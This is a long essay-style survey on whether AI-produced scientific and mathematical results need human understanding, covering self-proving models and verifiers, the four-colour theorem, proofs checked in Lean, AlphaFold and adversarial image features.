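Existing AI systems mostly give answers without certificates, but they can learn to supply them. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but can't tell from that score whether this answer is correct. A "self-proving" model also has to convince a verifier, a simple program that a person has written and proved sound. The model succeeds on only some proportion of questions, but the verifier's guarantee holds for every question and against every model. When the model fails, the student sees a rejected proof instead of believing a wrong answer.

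Researchers tried this on greatest common divisors, using a verifier that checks a certificate for each answer. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and its certificate is the pair 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks that equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so no common divisor can exceed 18. A false answer has no valid certificate. For example, 9 divides both numbers, but every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so none equals 9.

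A small transformer trained only to give the answer for pairs of numbers up to 10,000 was right 99.8% of the time. Amit and colleagues trained another on examples of accepted proofs, and it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted, raised the share it proved to 78.3%. A model shown the intermediate steps of the calculation during training did best, proving 96.0%.

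The first of the self-proving models therefore gave a correct answer without a valid proof in nearly four cases out of ten, and a user who accepted only proven answers would have rejected all of those. The task is also simple enough for schoolchildren to do with Euclid's algorithm, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to certify its answers but not that this saves any work. Each new ability needs its own training, and someone has to devise a verifier for it first.

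### When a person does the checking

A scientist may have to act as the verifier, and people make mistakes that the theorems leave out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for these mistakes in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Suppose that a check, when carried out correctly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that a person carries it out correctly with probability at least c. The false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). In one of their examples, a person who multiplies two matrices directly gets it right 93.8% of the time, and so might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds's test, each easier to carry out than direct multiplication, reduce that limit to 3.3%. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume these reliabilities, and direct multiplication would also meet their 5% target if it were somewhat easier than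 they suppose.

They also consider a conference schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. An organiser who checks requirements at random, and makes a mistake one time in ten, needs more than 300 checks that find no problem to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, if the mistakes were independent, would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time.

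Random checking works poorly here because a conflict may affect only one requirement in a hundred, whereas a single wrong entry in a matrix shows up in half of Freivalds's tests. A good check has to spread the error out, which is possible for proofs. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* describes a theorem that any proof can be rewritten in a longer form that can be verified by reading a few randomly chosen bits, provided a computer could check the original.

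### Where checking is difficult or impossible

Duede doubts that a good record is enough to justify relying on deep learning, but he accepts this view where scientists can verify outputs independently. In those cases, he writes, opacity becomes "epistemically irrelevant". In a separate paper, Duede (2022) gives an example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. They then found which three geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions and used them to form a conjecture. Counterexamples disproved the first version, but they proved a revised one. Because the proof doesn't mention the network, mathematicians can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

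Duede thinks opacity is a problem when scientists treat the output itself as a claim that needs justifying, or when someone bases a high-stakes decision, such as a medical diagnosis, on it. Mo (2026) likewise argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that proof made the network's opacity irrelevant in the knot study, and that fields without proof need another form of verification.

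An answer can be checked only if the question is precise enough, and making the question precise can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a formal statement doesn't show that it means the same as the original claim in ordinary language. Some disputes, such as contested judgements of value, have no agreed standard of truth to check against. Where there is a standard, an AI system may have written it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies answer keys, lists of criteria and software tests produced by language models, and finds that they can leave out acceptable answers or invent requirements. An easy check against a faulty standard does harm, because everything that relies on the standard inherits its mistakes.

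Many scientific checks are also weak, and when a check is weak, the source matters. If a check passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the source is right 90% of the time, about 0.6% of the answers that pass are wrong. If the source is right 1% of the time, about 83% of them are wrong. An AI system that generates thousands of candidates and keeps whatever passes may be right that rarely. Twenty rounds of Freivalds's test would reduce the 83% to about 0.01%, but few scientific checks are nearly that strict. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with no exact check, where selecting outputs by an approximate judgement of quality raises their average quality without guaranteeing that any of them is correct.

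Language models can act as approximate checkers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it appears that checking is easier than solving, because a grader choosing between "right" and "wrong" will often be right by luck. Zhang and colleagues report more direct evidence from simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model accepted 67% of the correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. A stronger pair of models did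 better on the same exam but still accepted 37% of the wrong answers. Questioning a stronger system protects a weaker one only if the chance that the questions will expose a false answer is known.

Finally, a reliable check may take too much work or come too late. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that for some tasks, checking an answer takes almost as much effort as finding it. Empirical claims often need laboratory tests, and Mo observes that AI systems have predicted far more protein structures than laboratories can examine, so scientists must choose which predictions to test. The forecast for Hurricane Melissa was precise, and anyone could check it by waiting a week, but people in Jamaica had to decide what to do before then.

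## The view that science needs people to understand the answer

A check can show that an answer is right without showing why. After Lean had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). Many people think that such an answer falls short of what science should provide. Some also doubt that anyone can be sure of an answer that nobody understands. Mathematicians and philosophers have been conflating these two complaints since the 1970s, when a computer helped to prove the four colour theorem about maps.

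### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They argued by contradiction, supposing that some maps need five colours and taking one with the fewest regions, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. This map can't contain a region with exactly three neighbours. If it did, someone could merge that region with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the region. Its three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the region, so the map would not need five colours.

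Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions *reducible* if an argument of this kind rules it out. Appel and Haken listed reducible arrangements and showed that the map would have to contain at least one, so no such map exists. Alfred Kempe had tried the same strategy in 1879 and thought that four cases would be enough. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), the successful proof needed more than a thousand, too many to work through in practice without a computer. Appel and Haken later recalled that mathematicians who had not followed the work were "rather dismayed".

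In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this dismay into an argument, which Secco and Pereira reconstruct. Traditional proofs are convincing, can in principle be fully formalised, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can go through them and grasp them as a whole. The four-colour proof was convincing and formalisable, but no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted the part they couldn't survey because they trusted the computer, and that trust rested on "a complex set of empirical factors". Running the program was therefore a kind of experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition known *a posteriori*, or partly from experience, and that mathematics could no longer claim to be more certain than natural science. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, applies the idea to AI, writing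 that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer and that AI is separating the two.

Other philosophers soon objected. Paul Teller thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who can't follow a good mathematician's argument doesn't conclude that it is a proof in some new sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's argument differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that relying on a calculation involves experience but denied that this was new, since it is just as true of calculations by hand. Dag Prawitz later sided with Tymoczko on how people know the theorem but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Appel remembered an early talk about the proof at which listeners over 40 couldn't believe a proof by computer, while younger listeners couldn't believe one with 700 pages of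 hand calculation.

The critics seem to be right about certainty. Tymoczko showed that belief in the theorem depends partly on facts about machines, but belief in a long hand calculation depends on facts about people, who get tired and are often less reliable than machines.

His notion of surveyability holds up better, although he used it loosely. Secco and Pereira make it more precise with a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Nobody could check every step of the four-colour proof, but anyone who took the trouble to learn its overall strategy could understand it, which may not be true of a machine's proof.

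### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, written in 1993, the geometer William Thurston interpreted the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem as having little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He thought mathematicians still wanted to understand why four colours are enough, not just know that they are. He compared them to people who use their first computer to print out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that they have no use for the list.

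The later history of the theorem mostly supports him. More than twenty years after the first proof, and after other mathematicians had found a second, Thomas still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. The computer scientist John McCarthy had suggested in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that a more intelligible and convincing proof would require using the computer more, ideally in a single run of a program proved correct. Georges Gonthier later had a proof assistant check the whole argument. After that there was very little reason to suspect an error, but mathematicians kept looking for other proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the latest, which interests mathematicians for what it shows about graphs, the networks of points and lines behind the problem.

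Thurston claims more broadly that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics. He uses the derivative as an example. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These ideas all lead to the same formal definition, and Thurston observes that the differences between them start to disappear when someone writes it down. A mathematician who has only the definition lacks these useful ways of thinking, although every theorem about derivatives still follows from it.

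He also had a painful example from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations (a topic in geometry) and published them in a terse style that few could follow. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and warning students away from it, though plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston decided he had been wrong to think people only wanted answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to convey his thinking in notes, which he sent to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. One career proves little, and Thurston says people also left because mathematicians want credit for theorems and he had already proved many of the best ones. But here correct, published results by a human did a subject little good because too few people could absorb them.

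*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was defending himself in this essay, which readers often treat as a neutral statement of what mathematics is for. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, because he had announced a major theorem without fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to the needs of others. Thurston did say he wasn't calling for weaker standards of proof, and he expected mathematicians to learn a lot from formalising their work by computer.

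### Answers and solutions

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and released a proof checked in Lean. Four days later the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, whose doubts about deep learning were discussed earlier, argued that the problem was still unsolved. In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), they distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the *logical* sense is a chain of valid deductions that a machine can check without understanding the mathematics. A proof in the *intelligible* sense gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they already know, and use to make further progress.

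For most of history, a correct proof normally came with an explanation, because a person could not produce a very complicated chain of deductions without first seeing some of the ideas that made the theorem true. An AI system can produce such a chain when no person has those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede call the result an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both logically correct and intelligible. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem and wants a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

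On this view, an argument must be intelligible and also establish its result. Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston conveyed a grand idea without establishing the result. *Epistemic Value of Proof* is more lenient and argues that a proof can have value for knowledge even if nobody could turn it into a formal one.

De Toffoli and Duede's second essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argues that proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians constantly trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes what happens when they can't. He says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", and that he won't *know* they are true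 until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman's standard is so strict that mathematicians don't know much of what they use. Thurston recalls learning as a student that they freely cite theorems whose proofs they haven't read in full. But he also found that when he doubted a result, he could ask people in the field, and they would explain it or send him to someone who could. Mathematicians who doubt a formal proof can run the checker again, which gives good evidence that the proof is correct but doesn't explain it.

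De Toffoli and Duede's wording is more disputable than the distinction behind it. Most mathematicians, even those who disliked the solution, would say that Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem. Refusing to call a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis a solution doesn't make the hypothesis any less certain, but a headline about an "empty triumph" may make readers think it does.

Some mathematicians value reliability above understanding. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, was intelligible but very hard to check, and formalising it took about 20 years of human labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Most people who depend on mathematics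 could agree with him. For example, an engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge needs it to be true but may have no interest in its proof.

### Understanding in the other sciences

Scientists outside mathematics had a similar experience with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from gene sequences. *Starting at Go* reports that many found it disquieting to have such accurate predictions without the general principles they expected from a scientific explanation. It compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets but reached their full power only when Newton worked out the mechanics behind them. *Scientific slop* takes the opposite view, noting that researchers everywhere adopted AlphaFold and concluding that they "valued the result, not the process". Their enthusiasm shows that a correct structure is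 useful without an explanation, but they may still have wanted one.

A subtler danger is that scientists may not notice what they fail to understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, describes three ways this could happen. Researchers with an illusion of *explanatory depth* believe they understand something because their model predicts it with, say, 97% accuracy, even though the model has little in common with the process that produced the data. Those with an illusion of *exploratory breadth* think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. Those with an illusion of *objectivity* believe an AI tool has no point of view, or represents everyone's, and overlook the views it has picked up from its developers and training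 data.

Messeri and Crockett compare the possible outcome to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". Their evidence for the first illusion comes from psychology experiments. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, even without having it explained to them. Other people overestimated what they knew after searching the internet, as did students after answering test questions with AI assistance. Most participants were not working scientists, so the experiments make the danger plausible without showing how common it is in laboratories. The danger is probably smallest where the opacity is most obvious. Hardly anyone who looks at millions of lines of Lean code will think they understand the Riemann hypothesis, but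 a fluent summary of the code might well make them think so.

### An oracle that never explains

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, October 2026) is the most systematic defence of human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They agree that people should use the oracle's vaccines, but argue that nobody could explain why the vaccines worked, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle disappeared. They assume throughout that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that better models won't make the argument obsolete.

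Heidari and Mohseni argue that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding. It is collective because different people can each hold a part of it, and durable because each generation has to pass it on to the next. A community that understands a result can explain it, challenge it, and keep the relevant skills without depending on a particular AI system. They therefore hold that scientists may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and that people must keep deciding which questions matter and what the findings mean. By this standard, AI can do most of the work of checking results that researchers already understand, but much less of the work of interpreting them, because researchers form their understanding by interpreting.

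They call a result *verified* but not yet *understood* when it has passed accepted checks but nobody can explain it. They want researchers to state in each paper whether a result is understood or only verified, and to repeat this whenever an argument relies on a result that nobody understands. Otherwise such results would spread through the literature unmarked.

One objection to this view is that scientists already depend on things they don't understand, as Hardwig's physicists did. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a scientist relies on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, there is no such person. They apply the same reasoning to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians came to accept partly because people had designed the strategy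 and understood the program that checked the cases.

*Of opaque oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) uses the case of AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists can rely on a neural network without trusting anyone to understand it. They need compelling empirical evidence that the network is reliable in the context where they use it, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly. Ortmann is responding to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who had argued that researchers normally cope with opacity by trusting colleagues who understand what they themselves do not, and that this fails for neural networks if nobody can understand everything a network has learned. Under Ortmann's conditions, scientists still have people to question, but only about the tests. The testers can tell a biologist how often AlphaFold2 is wrong, but they may not be able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

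In their response to Ortmann, Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability "may suffice for knowledge", but they hold that understanding is an aim of science in its own right. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Ortmann addresses when scientists may rely on a result and doesn't argue against wanting to understand it as well.

A harder problem for this view is that almost nobody understands some human results either. By 1993, Thurston believed that few mathematicians still understood foliations at anything close to the level the field had reached in his youth. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, notes that proofs in many areas have kept getting longer and harder for any one person to absorb. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees and that science loses some of it all the time. They say that in the past it usually passed to specialists,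 toolmakers or teachers, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone holding the understanding it displaces. Having a few people who understand a result is different from having none, since a single expert can teach others. But if the last experts retire without students, nobody understands the human proof any more, and it also fails the standard of durability.

### A means of checking and an aim in itself

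One argument for requiring human understanding is that people need it to know that an answer is right. This was a fair description of mathematics in 1993, and Thurston wrote that the reliability of theorems came mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and much less from formal checking. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before they could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. Expert understanding was a good guide to whether the approach would work, but it had not guaranteed that the proof was correct. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* still argues that answers are fragile if nobody can survey the steps behind them, because somebody very skilled has to check them. When a computer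 can check every step, this is a much weaker reason to insist on understanding than it used to be.

The claim is stronger in the empirical sciences, where no check covers every case. Heidari and Mohseni point out that people who understand a system's results can better anticipate and correct its failures. Even there, understanding is one safeguard among several. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium that way, because experience and trials show what the treatments do.

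The other claim is that understanding is one of the aims of science. Better checking can't refute this claim, but the claim gives no reason to doubt a checked answer. A mathematician can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still regard the work as unfinished. De Toffoli and Duede's distinction between answers and solutions mostly concerns this claim, as does Thurston's essay. Hales could accept the claim and still put reliability first.

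If understanding is an aim, it has to be weighed against other aims. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that AI had found and no one had explained, once clinical trials had shown that it worked. In an exceptional emergency, they would even let researchers postpone the work of understanding, provided that the people affected or their representatives had decided this democratically and openly. They also admit that resources spent on explaining results that already work are not available for finding new ones, and that people can die as a result.

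## The view that human standards of evidence are too narrow

Heidari and Mohseni make human understanding an aim of science. Other philosophers suspect that such requirements reflect the limits of human minds more than what is necessary for knowledge.

The strongest argument for this view compares reasoning with the senses. Scientists once expected evidence to end in something a person could see or hear, but they dropped that requirement long ago. A radio telescope now sends its output to other instruments before anyone looks at a picture. It would be arbitrary to reject radio waves from a galaxy as evidence because human eyes can't detect them, and it seems just as arbitrary to reject an inference because a human mind can't follow it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, sees little reason to suppose that evolution equipped people to predict things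 as complex as protein folding, which their ancestors never had to deal with. If scientists prefer short arguments only because people can't hold many things in mind at once, they will be biased against true answers that depend on many factors.

Humphreys uses the term *anthropocentric predicament* for the difficulty people face in understanding and evaluating scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. Kant and others had asked how people can know the world from a human point of view, but the theories they considered were made to fit human minds.

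Humphreys distinguished a *hybrid* scenario, in which machines do part of the science, from an *automated* one, in which they do all of it. In hybrid science, models have to suit both the computers that run them and the people who use the results, so human limits still matter. In an example he borrowed from the physicist Steven Weinberg, a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Fully automated science could ignore human abilities. Humphreys found the automated scenario more interesting but expected the hybrid one to last for the near term, and a forecaster who reads a hurricane's predicted track off a map is still doing hybrid science. Scientists may therefore still need standards that automated science could drop.

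### The AlphaFold trilemma

Zakharova (2024) takes a more radical position in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. By 2020, laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures, mostly by slow and expensive methods. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, and biologists use many of them untested. She presents three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
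2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

They conflict because nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which AlphaFold's predictions follow. If its weights contain one, that principle is strongly opaque.

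Zakharova thinks AlphaFold produces knowledge, since scientists treat its structures much as they treat measured ones. She also thinks a prediction needs a known principle behind it to count as scientific knowledge. Astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. A guru who had often correctly predicted Nobel-winning discoveries would not have scientific knowledge of the next one.

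Zakharova therefore rejects the claim that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird. Bird holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution, and that something counts as knowledge because of the role it plays there. On her account, he sets three conditions: the output must be a claim that can be true or false, there must be mechanisms that tend to filter out false claims, and the output must feed into further action or inquiry. AlphaFold's structures meet all three. Each is a claim about a protein's shape, researchers publish reviewed studies of how accurate the predictions are, and drug developers build on them. Song (2026) likewise stresses how closely such predictions are tied to other scientific work and to scientific communities.

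For Bird, a reviewed textbook in a library holds knowledge even when nobody has its contents in mind. Somebody could still open that textbook, but Zakharova does not require even this possibility of access. She argues that if machines wrote and reviewed a paper and others could draw further inferences from it, it would not matter whether any human had read it.

Her argument works much better for the structures than for the principle behind them. Anyone can look up the structures, so only the supposed principle is opaque. She assumes that this principle exists and doesn't address the possibility that AlphaFold relies on shortcuts unrelated to how proteins fold. It is also hard to see how anyone could filter errors out of a principle that nobody can read, except by testing the predictions.

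She considers a weaker requirement, which lets a prediction rest on enough data and suitable methods of filtering out errors instead of a known principle. She rejects it because it shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had assumed from the start. That seems a good reason to accept the requirement. It still excludes the guru, whose methods nobody has examined, and it doesn't credit science with a principle that no scientist has found.

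*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) offers some support for the assumption that AlphaFold contains something to learn about. Philosophers have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. The paper extends this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, arguing that their success suggests they accurately represent important aspects of the world. The strength of the argument depends on what kinds of pattern can make a network successful, and the best-studied evidence on that comes from image classifiers.

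### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many mistakes like the panda labelled a gibbon come from real patterns that people cannot see. Most researchers had previously attributed such mistakes to noise or quirks of the network.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right label. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every image in the worst way a small limit allows. Suppose the average is 0.8 for ear shape and 0.4 for a faint texture, and the allowed changes can lower these by 0.1 and 1.5. The worst-case averages are then 0.7 and −1.1. The texture helps with ordinary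 photographs but tends to point to the wrong label in the altered ones. An invisible change can reverse the texture's average because the texture is spread over thousands of pixel values, where tiny changes add up.

The researchers tested whether such features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. For each picture in a training set, they chose a class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network put the picture in that class, and gave it that label. A picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In a harsher version, they gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people can see would misclassify the test photographs.

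| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network scored above the 10% that guessing would get on CIFAR-10, so it had learned something about real cats from pictures in which no person could find a cat. Ilyas and colleagues say that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

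*Distill*, an online journal, published several responses. One of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the wrong labels leak information because a trained network chose them. It shows that a network can learn to classify correctly from unaltered, mislabelled pictures. The second network's success therefore doesn't prove that it learned from invisible patterns, although visible patterns can't easily explain its success in the harsher version.

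### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner connects these patterns with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next century's emeralds to be green. The best reason Goodman could find was that "green" is entrenched in human practice. W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. That is a reason to start from human categories, but it doesn't show that others would serve science worse, and a network that starts from different ones might get further.

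Buckner doesn't conclude that scientists should trust whatever a network finds. A pattern that predicts well isn't noise, but it may be an *artefact*, which the method of observation helps to create. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is coming from, although there is no flare in the scene. Similarly, when smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump. The overshoot marks the jump's position accurately but gives the wrong height, so whether to use it depends on what one wants to know. A pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to a person may be striking to them.

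Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a pattern is real. Researchers can find out which design choices produce which patterns. They can triangulate, looking for the same pattern with very different methods. They can also intervene on a pattern and see whether anything else changes. Buckner used to get migraine auras, a visual disturbance, whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the forest. If altering a pattern that AlphaFold responds to made a protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

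Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether pictures altered to fool the original also changed the copies' outputs. Many of the very slightly altered pictures did not, so those alterations had exploited a quirk of the original network. Stronger alterations mostly affected the copies too. However, the copies shared a design and a training method, so their agreement can't rule out an artefact of that method.

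Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared different training methods. They made one set of pictures with only the robust features and another with only the invisible ones. On one dataset, ordinary training on labelled pictures with only the invisible features gave 64.5% of the accuracy that unaltered photographs gave. With a diffusion model, which learns by restoring pictures spoiled by random noise, the invisible features gave 14.1%. The robust features gave 88.0% and 86.1% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts suited to one way of learning. That is probably right for many of them, but a real feature could also fail this kind of test. The extra colours that birds see, for example, would fail a similar one if all the other observers were human.

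Research on what causes this weakness is less advanced. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute it at least partly to networks packing more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions to keep separate. A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), finds that small networks trained to resist tampering drop the features that Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust, which leaves fewer to pack. Vulnerability would then depend on both the patterns in the data and how a network stores them, as we would expect from Buckner's idea of an artefact.

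### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that anything could reason in a way wholly unlike ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that an interpreter can't work out what a speaker's unfamiliar sounds mean without assuming something about what the speaker believes. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, about such things as whether it is raining. If no interpretation made the speaker mostly right, there would be no grounds for saying that the speaker had any beliefs, even mistaken ones. Davidson concluded that the idea of a language or way of thinking that nobody could translate makes no sense.

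One objection is that reasoning might exist even if nobody could recognise it. Present AI systems are also not wholly alien. AlphaFold gives the positions of atoms, and people could decode the small adding network because they already knew trigonometry. People can also rely on a system that doesn't reason, as they do with a thermometer. Davidson's argument is a bigger problem for Zakharova. Numbers in a network amount to a principle only under some interpretation, and if no human could ever interpret them, it is unclear what would justify calling them a principle of protein folding. Fully automated science has the same problem unless it produces something people can recognise as a success, such as a cure.

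### Losing the means to notice error

A more practical worry is that people rely on human standards, however narrow, to catch mistakes. People rejected the classifier that used snow to identify wolves because they knew that snow isn't part of a wolf. Testing it on pictures of wolves without snow would also have exposed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of that test, and it is hard to think of one for a pattern nobody can describe.

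Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who faces the generality problem when she consults a model about a puzzling case. She can't tell which past cases resemble this one without knowing what is causing the illness, which is what she asked the model. They argue that she has to ask what the model understands.

Queloz and Beckmann think the ordinary idea of understanding misleads people about language models. A person who explains a disease well can usually diagnose it too. In a language model, separate mechanisms of uneven quality may produce the explanation and the diagnosis, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of a good diagnosis. They would therefore revise the standard and look for sound mechanisms inside the model that control its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would put less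 weight on explanations made for users and have qualified experts check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Under both proposals, people would still help find errors.

### Which standards depend on human minds

Scientists don't have to accept or reject human standards as a package, because some depend on human minds much more than others.

| Standard | What can be settled whether or not people follow the reasoning | What depends on people |
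|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new cases | Whether the predicted event happens | Which cases to try, and how close is close enough |
| Replication | Whether a repeated measurement agrees | Which differences between two experiments matter |
| Mechanism | Whether changing the cause changes the effect | Whether the causes add up to an account that people can follow |
| Simplicity | Whether a model with fewer adjustable numbers predicts better | Which concepts count as basic |
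| Intelligibility | Nothing | Whether anyone grasps the answer |

Simplicity is the hardest standard to classify as either specific to humans or valid for any reasoner. It can guard against fitting noise, which is a danger for machines as well as people. But "green" looks simpler than "grue" (green if first examined before a certain date, otherwise blue) only to someone who starts with the concepts of green and blue. Goodman showed that a speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Winsberg adds in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that simple laws work for planets because the details of individual atoms make little difference at that scale. In a folding protein, the interactions of individual atoms all matter at once, so there is much less reason to expect a simple theory to be true.

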